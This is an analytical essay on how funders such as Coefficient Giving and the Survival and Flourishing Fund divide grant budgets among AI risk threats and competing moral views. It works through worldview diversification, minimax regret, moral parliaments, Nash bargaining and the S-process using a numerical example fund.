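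A funder who averages across moral views can reach opposite conclusions from the same views and probabilities, depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose a funder thinks there's a 50% chance that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a person, and a 50% chance that it counts for only a billionth as much. If the funder measures everything in people, a chicken is worth about 0.5% of a person on average, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is like helping 1,500 people and beats a grant that helps 1,000 people. If the funder measures everything in chickens, a person is worth about 500 million chickens on average, so the grant for 1,000 people is like helping 500 billion chickens and beats the grant for 300,000.

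Coefficient Giving therefore divides money mostly according to how credible it finds each worldview. It accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and concedes that many philosophers would dispute its claim that moral views have no common scale. Judging credibility also brings back some of the original problem, because if there's no neutral way to say which worldview is right, it's hard to see why one should get 50% of the money instead of 20%.

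The organisation doesn't apply this argument everywhere. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes an effort to equalise marginal returns within causes and "sometimes across" them. Doing that for animal welfare and AI safety would require a common scale. Perhaps the organisation compares causes that share a worldview and uses credibility for the rest, but Berger doesn't say which causes fall into each group.

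Its next argument, which works even if a common scale exists, is that returns fall as a cause receives more money. In 2016 Open Philanthropy guessed that giving ten times as much to a typical cause would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and $10m does five units of good under the best one and one unit under each of the others. A funder with $100m would then achieve ten units by spending it all on the best worldview, and 14 by giving $10m to each.

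On the same assumptions, funding only the best worldview would beat an even split if that worldview looked more than nine times as good as the others. The gap between hens and people could be 100 or 10,000 to one, far too large for diminishing returns to justify an even split. In such cases, the case for worldview diversification depends almost entirely on the claim that the values can't be compared.

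The remaining arguments are practical. A funder that already works in several areas can expand quickly when it changes its mind, apply lessons from one area to another, and attract staff with different outlooks. Berger, for example, spent most of his time at the organisation on global health, and at first he doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now thinks continued fast progress in AI is the most likely course. By the time he changed his mind, the organisation had experienced staff and grantees because it had funded AI safety since 2015.

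One of those grantees began as a side project by Stanford students. It received $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It is now called MATS and runs several cohorts a year, training about 100 AI safety researchers at a time. Coefficient Giving chose this example because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often early grants succeed.

### Choosing between threats inside the AI budget

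These arguments help a funder decide how much to spend on catastrophes as a whole, but they are little help in dividing that sum among AI threat models. This is because most AI risk work falls under one worldview, Global Catastrophic Risk, as would all three of the example fund's programmes. X and Y disagree about whether losing political freedom is worse than mass death, but both would count as wanting to prevent catastrophes.

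Some of Coefficient Giving's AI work does belong to another worldview. In 2026 the funder invited proposals, worth $10–30m in total, to help ensure that AI improves health and wellbeing, particularly for the global poor. But that work is mainly about spreading AI's benefits.

Coefficient Giving does separate biological threats from the rest. Its biosecurity team runs its own grant rounds, and in the 2026 call for proposals Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier to develop new biological weapons. One division oversees both the biosecurity fund and the main AI fund, according to *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026).

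Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants more than doubled from $30m in 2024 to $65m in 2025, but its grants for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding were between five and six times as large in both years. It gave no reason for the ratio when it published the figures. The ratio could reflect a policy, or the two teams may have grown at a similar pace.

Coefficient Giving divides its main AI fund by type of work. *Navigating Transformative AI* lists misuse, loss of control and drastic social change among the dangers, and says the fund supports four things: technical safety research, governance and policy, training and fieldbuilding, and projects that matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. A governance grant might reduce the risk of a takeover by AI, a seizure of power by people, or both, so an outsider can't tell from these categories how much money goes to each threat.

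*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), by one of the organisation's AI team leads, gives the best description of how staff choose grants. Staff assess applications, renew and expand past grants, and create new organisations. They create an organisation by identifying a critical gap, recruiting a founder and helping the project start. The team lead's examples of what is missing include a credible scorecard for AI companies, technology for checking that parties keep to AI agreements, and more specialised outside auditors.

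The same team lead says an organisation that could spend extra money usefully may still fall below the "ROI bar", the minimum expected return for a grant. If one bar applies to every AI grant, staff have to weigh threats against each other, at least implicitly. If they approve an alignment grant and reject a grant of the same size for preventing power seizures, they have judged that the first would do more good, even if nobody wrote down how bad either outcome would be.

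Other choices depend more on the judgement of individual grantmakers. *Build something important* lists projects that Coefficient Giving wants founders to start, each included because a grantmaker has thought about the problem and wants to fund a solution. According to the team lead, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30m in their first year, and perhaps more than $100m. Hiring a few people who worry most about one threat could therefore shift a lot of money towards it.

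Tractability has affected the budget too. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety, from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025. Berger says better AI models had made experiments more useful, so the work was now limited more by money and talent than by a lack of good research directions. In the example fund's terms, the organisation had raised its estimate of *s*, the share of a threat's probability that a grant removes.

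Berger also says the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and that it spreads its funding across work that seems useful in many possible futures. Most of its AI teams plan for both early and late dates for transformative AI, and one plans specifically for the next few years. Planning for a range of dates guards against bad forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but it doesn't settle a disagreement like the one between X and Y.

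Coefficient Giving gives no rule in any of these accounts for weighing a takeover by misaligned AI against a seizure of power by people, or either of them against an AI-assisted pandemic. One reasonable explanation is that many grants affect several threats. Another is that the quality of the applicants may matter more than small differences in probability. But a funder that wants to copy Coefficient Giving's method will have to find its own way to make these choices.

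The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has proposed redrawing the worldviews around different reasons for giving: reducing suffering, reliably increasing what humanity is capable of, and backing long shots that could have enormous effects. This would separate some moral outlooks that the usual division by cause mixes together. But most AI risk work would probably count as long shots, so a funder would still have to divide it by threat.

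A funder could instead divide worldviews more finely and treat people like X and Y as holding separate ones. Each worldview would get a budget for AI risk, to be spent on whatever does the most good by that worldview's values.

### Gains that separate budgets miss

Suppose X and Y each control half of the example fund's money, with the geometric pool and constant returns. X scores power-seizure work at 3.0 and pandemic work at 1.2, while Y scores them at 1.0 and 2.7. Both score alignment work at 2.31.

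X therefore funds power-seizure work and Y funds pandemic work. The fund's grants have an average score of (3.0 + 1.2) / 2, or 2.10, by X's values and (1.0 + 2.7) / 2, or 1.85, by Y's. If the fund had spent everything on alignment work, which neither ranks first, the average would have been 2.31 by either's values.

This is an instance of Sempere's objection that funders with fixed budgets miss changes that everyone would welcome. The objection doesn't require a common scale, because X compares 2.31 with 2.10 and Y compares 2.31 with 1.85, each using only their own values. So someone who thinks X's and Y's values can't be compared still has to answer it.

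One reply is that X and Y can trade, but neither would switch to alignment work unilaterally. The table shows the average score of each combination of choices by each person's values.

| | Y funds pandemic work | Y funds alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| X funds power-seizure work | X 2.10, Y 1.85 | X 2.65, Y 1.65 |
| X funds alignment work | X 1.75, Y 2.50 | X 2.31, Y 2.31 |

X gets a higher score by funding power-seizure work whatever Y does, and Y is in the same position with pandemic work. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that both like less than another available one. To avoid that result, X and Y need an agreement that somebody will enforce. Enforcement is easier inside a single fund than between two foundations, because the fund can refuse to pay out unless both keep to the agreement.

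Sempere accepts that trade can solve the problem, but he dislikes how it sets the exchange rate between causes. The rate may depend on who bargains harder rather than on how much good the money does. He thinks a funder would often satisfy its own preferences better by asking directly how much it values each outcome. That advice suits a single donor unsure of their own values better than it suits X and Y, two people with settled and different views.

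Sempere's original case was about a funder that gives two causes the same amounts every year. In a year when one cause has few good proposals and the other has many, the funder pays for weak projects in the first and turns away strong ones in the second. The next year, the reverse may happen. The funder could have achieved more in both causes by moving money between them from year to year.

One reader replied that this also happens within a single worldview whenever a funder fixes its yearly spending, and that the solution is to let each budget save for later years or borrow from them. But if worldviews can also borrow from each other, an AI team that becomes more alarmed every year may keep borrowing from the animal welfare budget and never pay it back. Separate budgets exist partly to protect other causes in case one group's alarm is misplaced. The funder could ask the AI team to say in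 advance what evidence would make it less worried, though working that out would take a lot of thought.

Sempere also worried about how fixed budgets work when circumstances change a lot. If every animal except one koala died, a budget reserved for animals would go entirely to the koala. Another reader answered that a funder should define its budgets by values instead of by causes. People who care about animals usually care about humans too, so they would spend the money on humans. The example fund follows this advice, since X's money isn't reserved for power-seizure work. If the pooled probability of takeover rose above 3%, X's money would move to alignment work without any negotiation.

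The effort needed to compare grants across causes is a stronger reason for fixed budgets. In 2018 Open Philanthropy argued that it was impractical to compare every grant with the options in every other cause, because the specialist who understands a grant usually knows little about those options. Steady budgets also let specialists plan several years ahead.

The example fund would need accurate forecasts to find the gain. Moving all the money to alignment work benefits both X and Y only if the probability of takeover is between 2.10% and 2.7%. Below that range X would lose, and above it Y would choose alignment work anyway. If the true figure were 1.9%, the deal would leave X worse off (1.9 against 2.10) and Y barely better off (1.9 against 1.85). The panels' forecasts are 0.5% and 10%, so the fund can't be confident that the probability falls in that narrow range.

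The gain also shrinks if returns fall as programmes grow. Suppose returns are logarithmic, nobody else funds these programmes, and X and Y each take account of what the other spends. Both then give some money to alignment work even without an agreement to do so.

| | Alignment work | Pandemic work | Power-seizure work |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y decide separately | 29% | 34% | 37% |
| An agreement that both prefer | 37% | 30% | 33% |

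X and Y each still give alignment work less than both would like, partly because each benefits from the other's spending on it. But the agreement is worth only as much to X as a 1% increase in the total budget, and to Y as a 2% increase, compared with 10% and 25% under constant returns. A fund whose programmes quickly run short of good projects may reasonably decide that such small gains don't justify paying staff to look for them.

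### Spreading money to limit regret

A funder with only one set of values, and whose returns don't fall, can also have a reason to diversify, which is to limit its regret. Regret is the gap between the good its money did and the good it could have done if the funder had known which programme was better. The minimax rule chooses the split that minimises the largest possible regret.

Suppose a funder divides its money between programmes A and B, and gives a share *x* to A. The regret per dollar is:

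*if A was better: (1 − x) × (A's value − B's value)*

*if B was better: x × (B's value − A's value)*

The funder doesn't know either value, but it knows the highest and lowest that each could be. Its regret is greatest if A turns out as good as possible and B as bad as possible, or the reverse. If it moves money towards A, it reduces the first of these regrets and increases the second, so the largest regret is smallest when the two are equal:

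*u = A's highest value − B's lowest value*

*d = B's highest value − A's lowest value*

*x = u / (u + d)*

A funder using the minimax rule splits the money between the two programmes unless one's worst case is at least as good as the other's best. A funder maximising expected value would give all of it to the programme with the better average outcome.

For the example fund, let A be alignment work. It scores 10 if Panel 1 is right about takeover and 0.5 if Panel 2 is right. By X's values, the best alternative is power-seizure work, which scores 3.0 under both panels. So *u* is 7, *d* is 2.5, and alignment work gets 74% of the money. By Y's values, the best alternative is pandemic work at 2.7, and alignment work gets 77%. Under this rule, X and Y both give alignment work roughly three quarters of the budget, without the fund having to pool the panels' forecasts first.

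But the answer depends entirely on the extremes. If the fund set the highest possible chance of takeover at 20%, alignment work would get 87% by X's values, even if hardly anyone thought takeover was that likely. Most real uncertainties have no obvious upper limit, so the fund would have to pick one. The rule also ignores how credible each panel is, though funders usually have some opinion about that.

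The minimax rule doesn't stop tiny probabilities of enormous losses from dominating the fund's budget either. A programme against the suffering of AI systems on a vast scale scored 1,000 if the probability was one in a million and 1 if it was one in a billion. If X had to choose between that programme and power-seizure work, the rule would give 99.8% of the money to the AI-suffering programme, because the fund would have far more to regret if it ignored a real danger on that scale.

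The rule can't replace Coefficient Giving's philosophical argument, because it subtracts one programme's value from another's, which requires a common scale. A funder can use it to handle uncertainty about facts, or about values it has already expressed in the same units.

The forum writer who derived this result also simulated a funder that dislikes risk. The expected-value rule was right most often, but its errors were larger than those of the alternatives. Giving each cause money in proportion to the best guess of its value, a simpler rule than minimax, came closest to the ideal split on average. If the example fund averages X's and Y's scores, this rule produces the same split as an expected-value calculation with logarithmic returns.

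Whether a funder should dislike this kind of risk is a moral question, and one reader gave a good reason to doubt that it should. A funder might have to choose between a 60% chance of helping two people and helping one of them for certain, chosen by a coin toss. If it dislikes risk enough, it will help one for certain. But each of the two people would prefer the gamble, which gives them a 60% chance of being helped instead of 50%.

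## Votes and bargains among moral views

When X and Y each control half of the example fund's money, X funds power-seizure work and Y funds pandemic work, although both would do better if all the money went to alignment work. A fund can avoid this by making one joint decision. The fund gives each moral outlook influence in proportion to how credible it seems or how many people hold it, then uses a fair procedure to set the budget.

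Philosophers designed most of these procedures for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Such a person might have a credence, or degree of belief, of 60% in one theory and 40% in another. A fund can apply the same procedures to people who disagree, with their shares of influence in place of credences. The procedures need different information:

| Procedure | What it needs from each view | Does it compare strength of preference between views? |
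|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | First choice | No |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Strength of preference | Yes |
| Borda count | Full ranking | No |
| Moral parliament | Strength of preference, for the negotiations | No |
| Nash bargaining | Strength of preference, and a fallback if talks fail | No |
| Property rights | How it would spend its own share, and strength of preference for any trades | No |

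The example fund's scores measure strength of preference within each view. Under the geometric pool, the step from pandemic work (1.2) to alignment work (2.31) matters more on view X than the step from alignment work to power-seizure work (3.0). The calculations below use this pool, constant returns and, at first, equal influence for X and Y.

### Following, averaging and ranking

The simplest procedure is to follow the moral theory in which one has the most credence. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute ban on eating pork.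 Under this procedure she would eat the pie, although she thinks there is a 60% chance that doing so is wrong.

A variant picks the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, with a probability of 50%. But this ignores the stakes, since Kira loses only a little pleasure by ordering the curry if only human welfare matters, but does serious harm by ordering the linguine if clams matter. Newberry and Ord think a procedure that considers stakes would probably choose the curry.

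One such procedure, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies an option's value under each theory by the credence in that theory, then adds up the results. For the example fund, this means averaging X's and Y's scores, which puts alignment work first. But this ranking assumes that a point on X's scale matters as much as a point on Y's. If one point on Y's scale mattered as much as three on X's, pandemic work would come first.

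A fund with no idea of the exchange rate can rescale each person's scores so that the worst programme gets 0 and the best gets 1. Alignment work then scores 0.62 for X and 0.77 for Y, an average of 0.69, while the other two programmes average 0.50. Rescaling gives X and Y an equal say, but the fund can't tell from the rescaled scores whether one has more at stake.

A Borda count uses only rankings. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* describes a version in which a programme's score under each moral view is the number of programmes ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The fund then weights each score by its credence in that view.

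| | X's rank | X's points | Y's rank | Y's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment work | 2nd | 0 | 2nd | 0 | 0 |
| Pandemic work | 3rd | −2 | 1st | +2 | 0 |
| Power-seizure work | 1st | +2 | 3rd | −2 | 0 |

All three tie. Power-seizure work would win if X had 51% of the influence, and pandemic work would win if Y did. Alignment work can't win outright however the influence is split, because the count doesn't reflect how close it comes to each person's favourite.

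### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) used a parliament as a metaphor for moral uncertainty but left many details open. Newberry and Ord fill in some of the rules. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate, and can trade votes or propose compromises, before each votes for one option. A lottery then picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

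Suppose X and Y have 50 delegates each. If they make no deal, power-seizure work and pandemic work each have a 50% chance of getting the whole budget. On average, that lottery is worth the same to each side as the half-and-half split, so both would rather vote for alignment work. They would make this deal as long as X had between 24% and 61% of the seats. Outside that range, the larger side would do better on average with the lottery.

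Under majority voting, a side with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. The lottery gives even a small minority some chance of winning, so the majority has a reason to offer it something. But the lottery could hand the whole budget to a programme that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates should negotiate believing that a lottery will follow, but that the option with the most votes should then win. They admit that members of a real parliament would realise there was no lottery. X and Y would realise this too, and whoever had more delegates would stop compromising.

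### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined negotiations with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a fallback, which is what each side gets if talks fail. The best budget is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the fallback:

*(X's score − X's fallback)^w × (Y's score − Y's fallback)^(1 − w)*

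Here *w* is X's share of the influence. When X and Y have equal influence, the exponents are equal and don't affect which budget wins.

If the fallback is the half-and-half split, X gets 2.10 and Y gets 1.85 without a deal. Pandemic work gets nothing in the best budget, so the only unknown is power-seizure work's share, *c*. Alignment work gets the rest, and its score to three decimals is 2.308:

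*X's score = 2.308 × (1 − c) + 3.0 × c = 2.308 + 0.692c*

*Y's score = 2.308 × (1 − c) + 1.0 × c = 2.308 − 1.308c*

*product of gains = (0.208 + 0.692c) × (0.458 − 1.308c)*

The product is largest where a small change in *c* no longer affects it:

*0.692 × (0.458 − 1.308c) = 1.308 × (0.208 + 0.692c)*

*c = 0.025*

Alignment work gets about 97.5% of the money and power-seizure work about 2.5%. X ends up with 2.33 and Y with 2.28, both well above the fallback.

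Power-seizure work gets a small share of the money because X gains less than Y from a budget spent entirely on alignment work. Moving 1% of that budget to power-seizure work raises X's gain by 3.3% and lowers Y's by 2.9%, so the product of the two gains rises. Only these percentages matter, so the formula needs no exchange rate between the two views' scales. If Y's numbers were all ten times as large, the percentages and the resulting budget would be the same.

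Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the formula works with expected scores, so it treats a divided budget and a lottery for the whole budget as equally good. The example fund could just as well give power-seizure work a 2.5% chance of receiving everything. This is a drawback because most people who want to divide their giving between two causes would not be equally happy to toss a coin for all of it.

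Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness in their 2019 draft. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than expected choiceworthiness with rescaled values.

### Property rights

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd 2022) starts from a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Many people would find it natural for the donor to split the money 60/40. Lloyd explains this split by treating each theory as the owner of a share of the donor's resources, to be used as that theory recommends. The approach also allows theories to trade and make contracts with each other, including contracts about the future.

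For X and Y, ownership alone leads to the half-and-half split. Many different contracts would be better for both. For example, both would gain from giving alignment work 70% and power-seizure work 30%, or from giving alignment work 85% and pandemic work 15%. They would need something like the Nash formula to choose between them.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* likewise gives the agent representing each moral theory a share of the resources, then lets the agents negotiate. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already use something like proportional splitting to distribute billions of dollars, even though no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported it.

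Dividing the budget among moral theories in proportion to their credence limits the influence of extreme views. Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory with 1% credence can control the whole budget if the stakes are high enough by its standards. With proportional shares, it controls only 1%, unless a trade with other theories changes that. But the same limit applies to a theory that is right about enormous stakes.

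### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities has built an online tool that lets donors compare several of these procedures. The tool represents a worldview as a set of scores from 0 to 1 for the importance of things like animals, future people, justice and avoiding risk. A Kantian worldview, for example, gives humans full weight and other animals none.

Each of the tool's 19 invented projects has settings for whom it helps, what kind of good it does and how likely it is to fail or backfire. It also has a scale, the value it would create if it succeeded and one cared fully about all its effects. The tool combines these into a score for each project under each worldview, and an allocation method turns the scores into a budget.

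In one example, Rethink Priorities modelled its parliament on the effective altruism movement. In a 2019 survey of the movement, 67% of respondents identified with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology, which judges actions by moral rules. Utilitarian worldviews got two thirds of the seats, and a quarter of those seats went to versions that count suffering but not pleasure. The delegates chose among nine projects, three each for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

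| Allocation method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Catastrophic risk |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mix of causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Proportional shares, with or without Nash bargaining | The widest mix |

In ranked-choice voting, the project with the fewest first-choice votes is eliminated, and each delegate who voted for it has their vote moved to their next choice. In approval voting, delegates approve every budget that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal one, and the budget with the most approvals wins. No budget meets that threshold for both X and Y. A budget spent entirely on alignment work gives Y 85% of the maximum value but X only 77%. Both would approve that budget if the threshold were 75%.

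Factual assumptions can matter as much as the method. The Cassandra Fund, a project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed, has a default scale more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. But it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting when all worldviews had equal seats. After Rethink Priorities made the scale ten times larger, the first two methods favoured the project, but approval voting still didn't. A tenfold error in scale is easy to imagine, since the example fund's panels' forecasts of takeover differ by a factor of twenty.

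### Why bargains change the shares

Moral views with equal shares may end up with unequal spending if they can bargain. Rethink Priorities describes four kinds of deal that could change the split.

A compromise sends both sides' money to a project that is neither side's favourite. As a rule of thumb, each side has to rate that project at least half as good as its own favourite, because pooling doubles the money. The threshold is higher when each side also values what the other would have funded. X gets some value from Y's pandemic work, so X will accept alignment work only if it is at least 70% as good as power-seizure work (2.10 / 3.0), and it is 77% as good. Falling returns raise the threshold further. The tool assumes falling returns, which helps explain why it rarely finds a bargain.

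Donors can trade when their favourite projects cancel each other out. Suppose one donor funds gun rights campaigns and another funds gun control campaigns. If they both give to Oxfam instead, both achieve something, even if neither thinks Oxfam is the best charity. Donors who fund opposing campaigns over a pause in AI development could do the same.

In a wager between two moral views, money changes hands depending on what happens. The side that expects rapid progress in AI could take extra money now and promise to give more to global health later if the progress doesn't come. In a loan, the side with more urgent projects takes money now and pays it back later. Both depend on someone keeping a promise, but Rethink Priorities expects wagers to be among the most common bargains because the two sides don't have to like any of the same projects.

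### How the fund divides views and options

Following the favourite theory can go badly wrong if someone divides a theory into versions. Newberry and Ord imagine a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread equally over ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Each version has only 9%, so the person follows egoism. The Nash formula avoids this problem because the exponents of identical views add up, so two copies with 30% and 20% of the influence have the same effect as a single view with 50%.

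A Borda count has a similar weakness, because its result can depend on how the options are divided. Suppose the example fund divides pandemic work into vaccines and air filters, and X and Y both think vaccines are slightly better. Vaccines then get +3 points from Y and −1 from X, and come first. If the fund had divided either of the other programmes instead, the better half of that programme would have won. The fund should therefore fix its list of programmes before anyone ranks them.

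Rescaled choiceworthiness can change its answer when someone adds a hopeless option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grantmaker who is unsure whether animals matter and has four applications:

| Application | Value if all species matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
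| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and without the migraine application, eradication has the highest rescaled average, 0.70. Adding the migraine application extends the first theory's scale down to −50, which shrinks the differences between the other three options on that scale. Cash transfers then win by 0.93 to 0.91, although the migraine research is never the best option under either theory. The remedy is to remove any option that is no better than another under either theory and worse under at least one before rescaling.

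Bargains also depend on how many decisions they cover at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the case of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1m either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters most, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters most.

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin both times under the Nash formula, and the result scores an average of 0 under each theory on a scale from −10 to 10. If she bargains over both together, she lets two people die and gives money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 under each theory. A fund should therefore bargain over a year's budget instead of one grant at a time. Bargaining over every future decision together would be better still in theory, but Newberry and Ord consider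 it impractical.

### The fallback, the reports and the weights

Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so anyone who models them as bargaining has to choose what happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks, including doing nothing and giving each theory its worst available result. With either of these two, the example fund gives all its money to alignment work. But if the fallback is whatever X prefers, no deal can be better for X, and all the money goes to power-seizure work.

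A badly chosen fallback can let a tiny minority win. Suppose giving in to a view with 1% of the influence would cost the majority one point. Failed talks would cost the majority 99 points more than giving in, but would leave the minority no worse off than if the majority had got its way. The Nash formula then gives the minority everything, in effect rewarding a threat. A proportional split is a safer fallback because neither side can use it to threaten the other in this way.

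Misreporting is a more serious problem for a fund than for a single donor. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, argues that theories can't lie about their rankings, and that a person who misstated them would only be deceiving themselves. X and Y are two people, though, and either could gain by lying:

- If the fund averages their valuations, X can get the whole budget for power-seizure work by rating a seizure of power at 73 instead of 60.
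- If it uses the Nash formula, X can raise power-seizure work's share from 2.5% to about 15% by rating a takeover at 93 instead of 100.

The fund could ask for valuations before it reveals the forecasts or the procedure, which would make it harder for respondents to work out which false valuations would help them.

Somebody also has to set the weights. The table shows what happens if X's share of the influence rises from 50% to 60%.

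| Procedure | Equal influence | X has 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Tie between pandemic and power-seizure work | All power-seizure work |
| Expected choiceworthiness | All alignment work | All alignment work |
| Borda count | Three-way tie | All power-seizure work |
| Moral parliament, if delegates must agree on one programme | All alignment work | All alignment work |
| Nash bargaining from proportional shares | 97.5% alignment, 2.5% power-seizure work | 73% alignment, 27% power-seizure work |
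| Property rights without trade | 50% pandemic, 50% power-seizure work | 40% pandemic, 60% power-seizure work |

A survey can show how many people hold a moral view, as in the tool's model of the effective altruism movement, but a popular view may still be wrong. Weighting views by credibility instead returns the decision to the donor or the staff. Supporters of these procedures can fairly reply that funders who state no weights still favour some views over others.

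### Delegates who disagree about facts

So far, X and Y have shared a forecast. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* describes a parliament whose delegates disagree about strategy as well as values. For example, some delegates want a small, committed movement that works mostly on AI safety, while others want a mass movement with many causes. Rethink Priorities offers this parliament as a template and doesn't endorse its numbers.

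Suppose the example fund's delegates also bring their own forecasts. X believes Panel 1 and Y believes Panel 2, so alignment work scores 10 for X and 0.5 for Y. X now wants to fund alignment work, and Y still wants to fund pandemic work. No other budget is better for both than an equal split between those two programmes, so alignment work gets 50% of the money instead of 97.5%. Panel 2's forecast has gained a lot of influence because Y controls half the seats, regardless of the panel's record.

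Bets make this worse. Suppose X thinks there is a 60% chance that an outside evaluator will find dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030, and Y thinks there is a 20% chance. If they each bet $10m of their budgets on it at even odds, X expects to gain $2m on average and Y expects to gain $6m, although the bet adds nothing to the fund's budget.

Before approving a deal, the fund can recalculate both sides' scores with one shared forecast and refuse the deal if either side would lose. This also guards against agreements that rest on opposite beliefs. The bet above fails because no single probability makes both sides expect to gain, but other wagers can pass. If a finding of dangerous abilities would make alignment work more useful, and a clean result would make pandemic work the better use of money, X and Y could both gain by agreeing to move money according to the result, even if they shared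 the same forecast.

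## Evaluators who state what each extra dollar is worth

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs Jaan Tallinn's grant rounds, asks its advisers how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant. SFF calls this method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Votes and bargains start instead from each side's scores for whole programmes. The S-process doesn't require anyone to state a probability or a moral theory.

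### How the S-process works

SFF's advisers, called recommenders, draw a curve for each application they evaluate, showing how the value of the next dollar falls as the applicant receives more money. In the 2021 round, they defined each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which extra money becomes useless, and how much the curve bends in between. They also drew a curve for saving money for later rounds.

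The recommenders then read each other's notes, argue and revise their curves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says they have used approval voting to choose which topics to discuss. Tallinn draws similar curves to show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar.

A program uses both sets of curves to simulate the spending. In 2021, the simulated recommenders took turns giving $1,000 to the applicant where it would do the most good according to their own curves. Tallinn can change the final amounts and make grants that the process didn't recommend.

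Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and repeat recommender, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the core of the process has stayed the same since 2021, apart from a new preliminary round. He explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that by 2024, applications normally had to win at least $10,000 from a separate group of "speculation granters" before they reached the recommenders.

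### A case with two recommenders

Suppose the example fund has $400,000 to give and two applicants, a vaccine lab and a team that works on preventing AI-enabled coups. Two recommenders, Ruth and Tom, each draw a straight line for each applicant.

| | Coup-prevention team | Vaccine lab |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | First dollar worth 9, falling to 0 at $150,000 | First dollar worth 6, falling to 0 at $600,000 |
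| Tom | Worth 0 throughout | First dollar worth 10, falling to 0 at $2m |

The fund trusts Ruth and Tom equally, so they take turns. To keep the case short, each turn is worth $50,000.

| Turn | Recommender | Next dollar to the team | Next dollar to the lab | Who gets $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | 9.0 | 6.0 | Team |
| 2 | Tom | 0 | 10.0 | Lab |
| 3 | Ruth | 6.0 | 5.5 | Team |
| 4 | Tom | 0 | 9.75 | Lab |
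| 5 | Ruth | 3.0 | 5.0 | Lab |
| 6 | Tom | 0 | 9.25 | Lab |
| 7 | Ruth | 3.0 | 4.0 | Lab |
| 8 | Tom | 0 | 8.75 | Lab |

The team gets $100,000, although Tom thinks it would waste every dollar. It would get the same amount even if Ruth directed only a quarter of the money, because she would spend both of her turns on the team. If grants needed a majority, the team would get nothing, because Ruth and Tom would both have to agree.

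Averaging the curves would give the lab everything, because its next dollar is still worth 5.0 on average after it has received all $400,000, while the team's first dollar is worth 4.5. Averaging also treats Ruth's points as equal to Tom's. Taking turns avoids that assumption, since doubling all of Ruth's numbers would leave her choices unchanged.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system, by design, generally favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

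### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, split into three tracks. Recommended grants totalled $34.33m, above SFF's estimate of $10–20m. About $9.7m of this was in matching pledges, which pay out only if an organisation raises money from other donors.

| Who directed the money | Recommenders | SFF's estimate ($m) | Amount ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
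| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | Simulated | None given | 3.58 |

Support from one track was sometimes enough for a large grant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was recommended for $1.607m, of which $1.561m came from the Freedom Track. The Main Track contributed only $46,000, but that doesn't mean its members disliked the institute, because recommenders have little reason to add more once others have covered most of what an applicant can use. The institute's president, Nate Soares, was also one of the six Main Track recommenders, and the 2021 rules barred recommenders from funding organisations where they had a conflict of interest.

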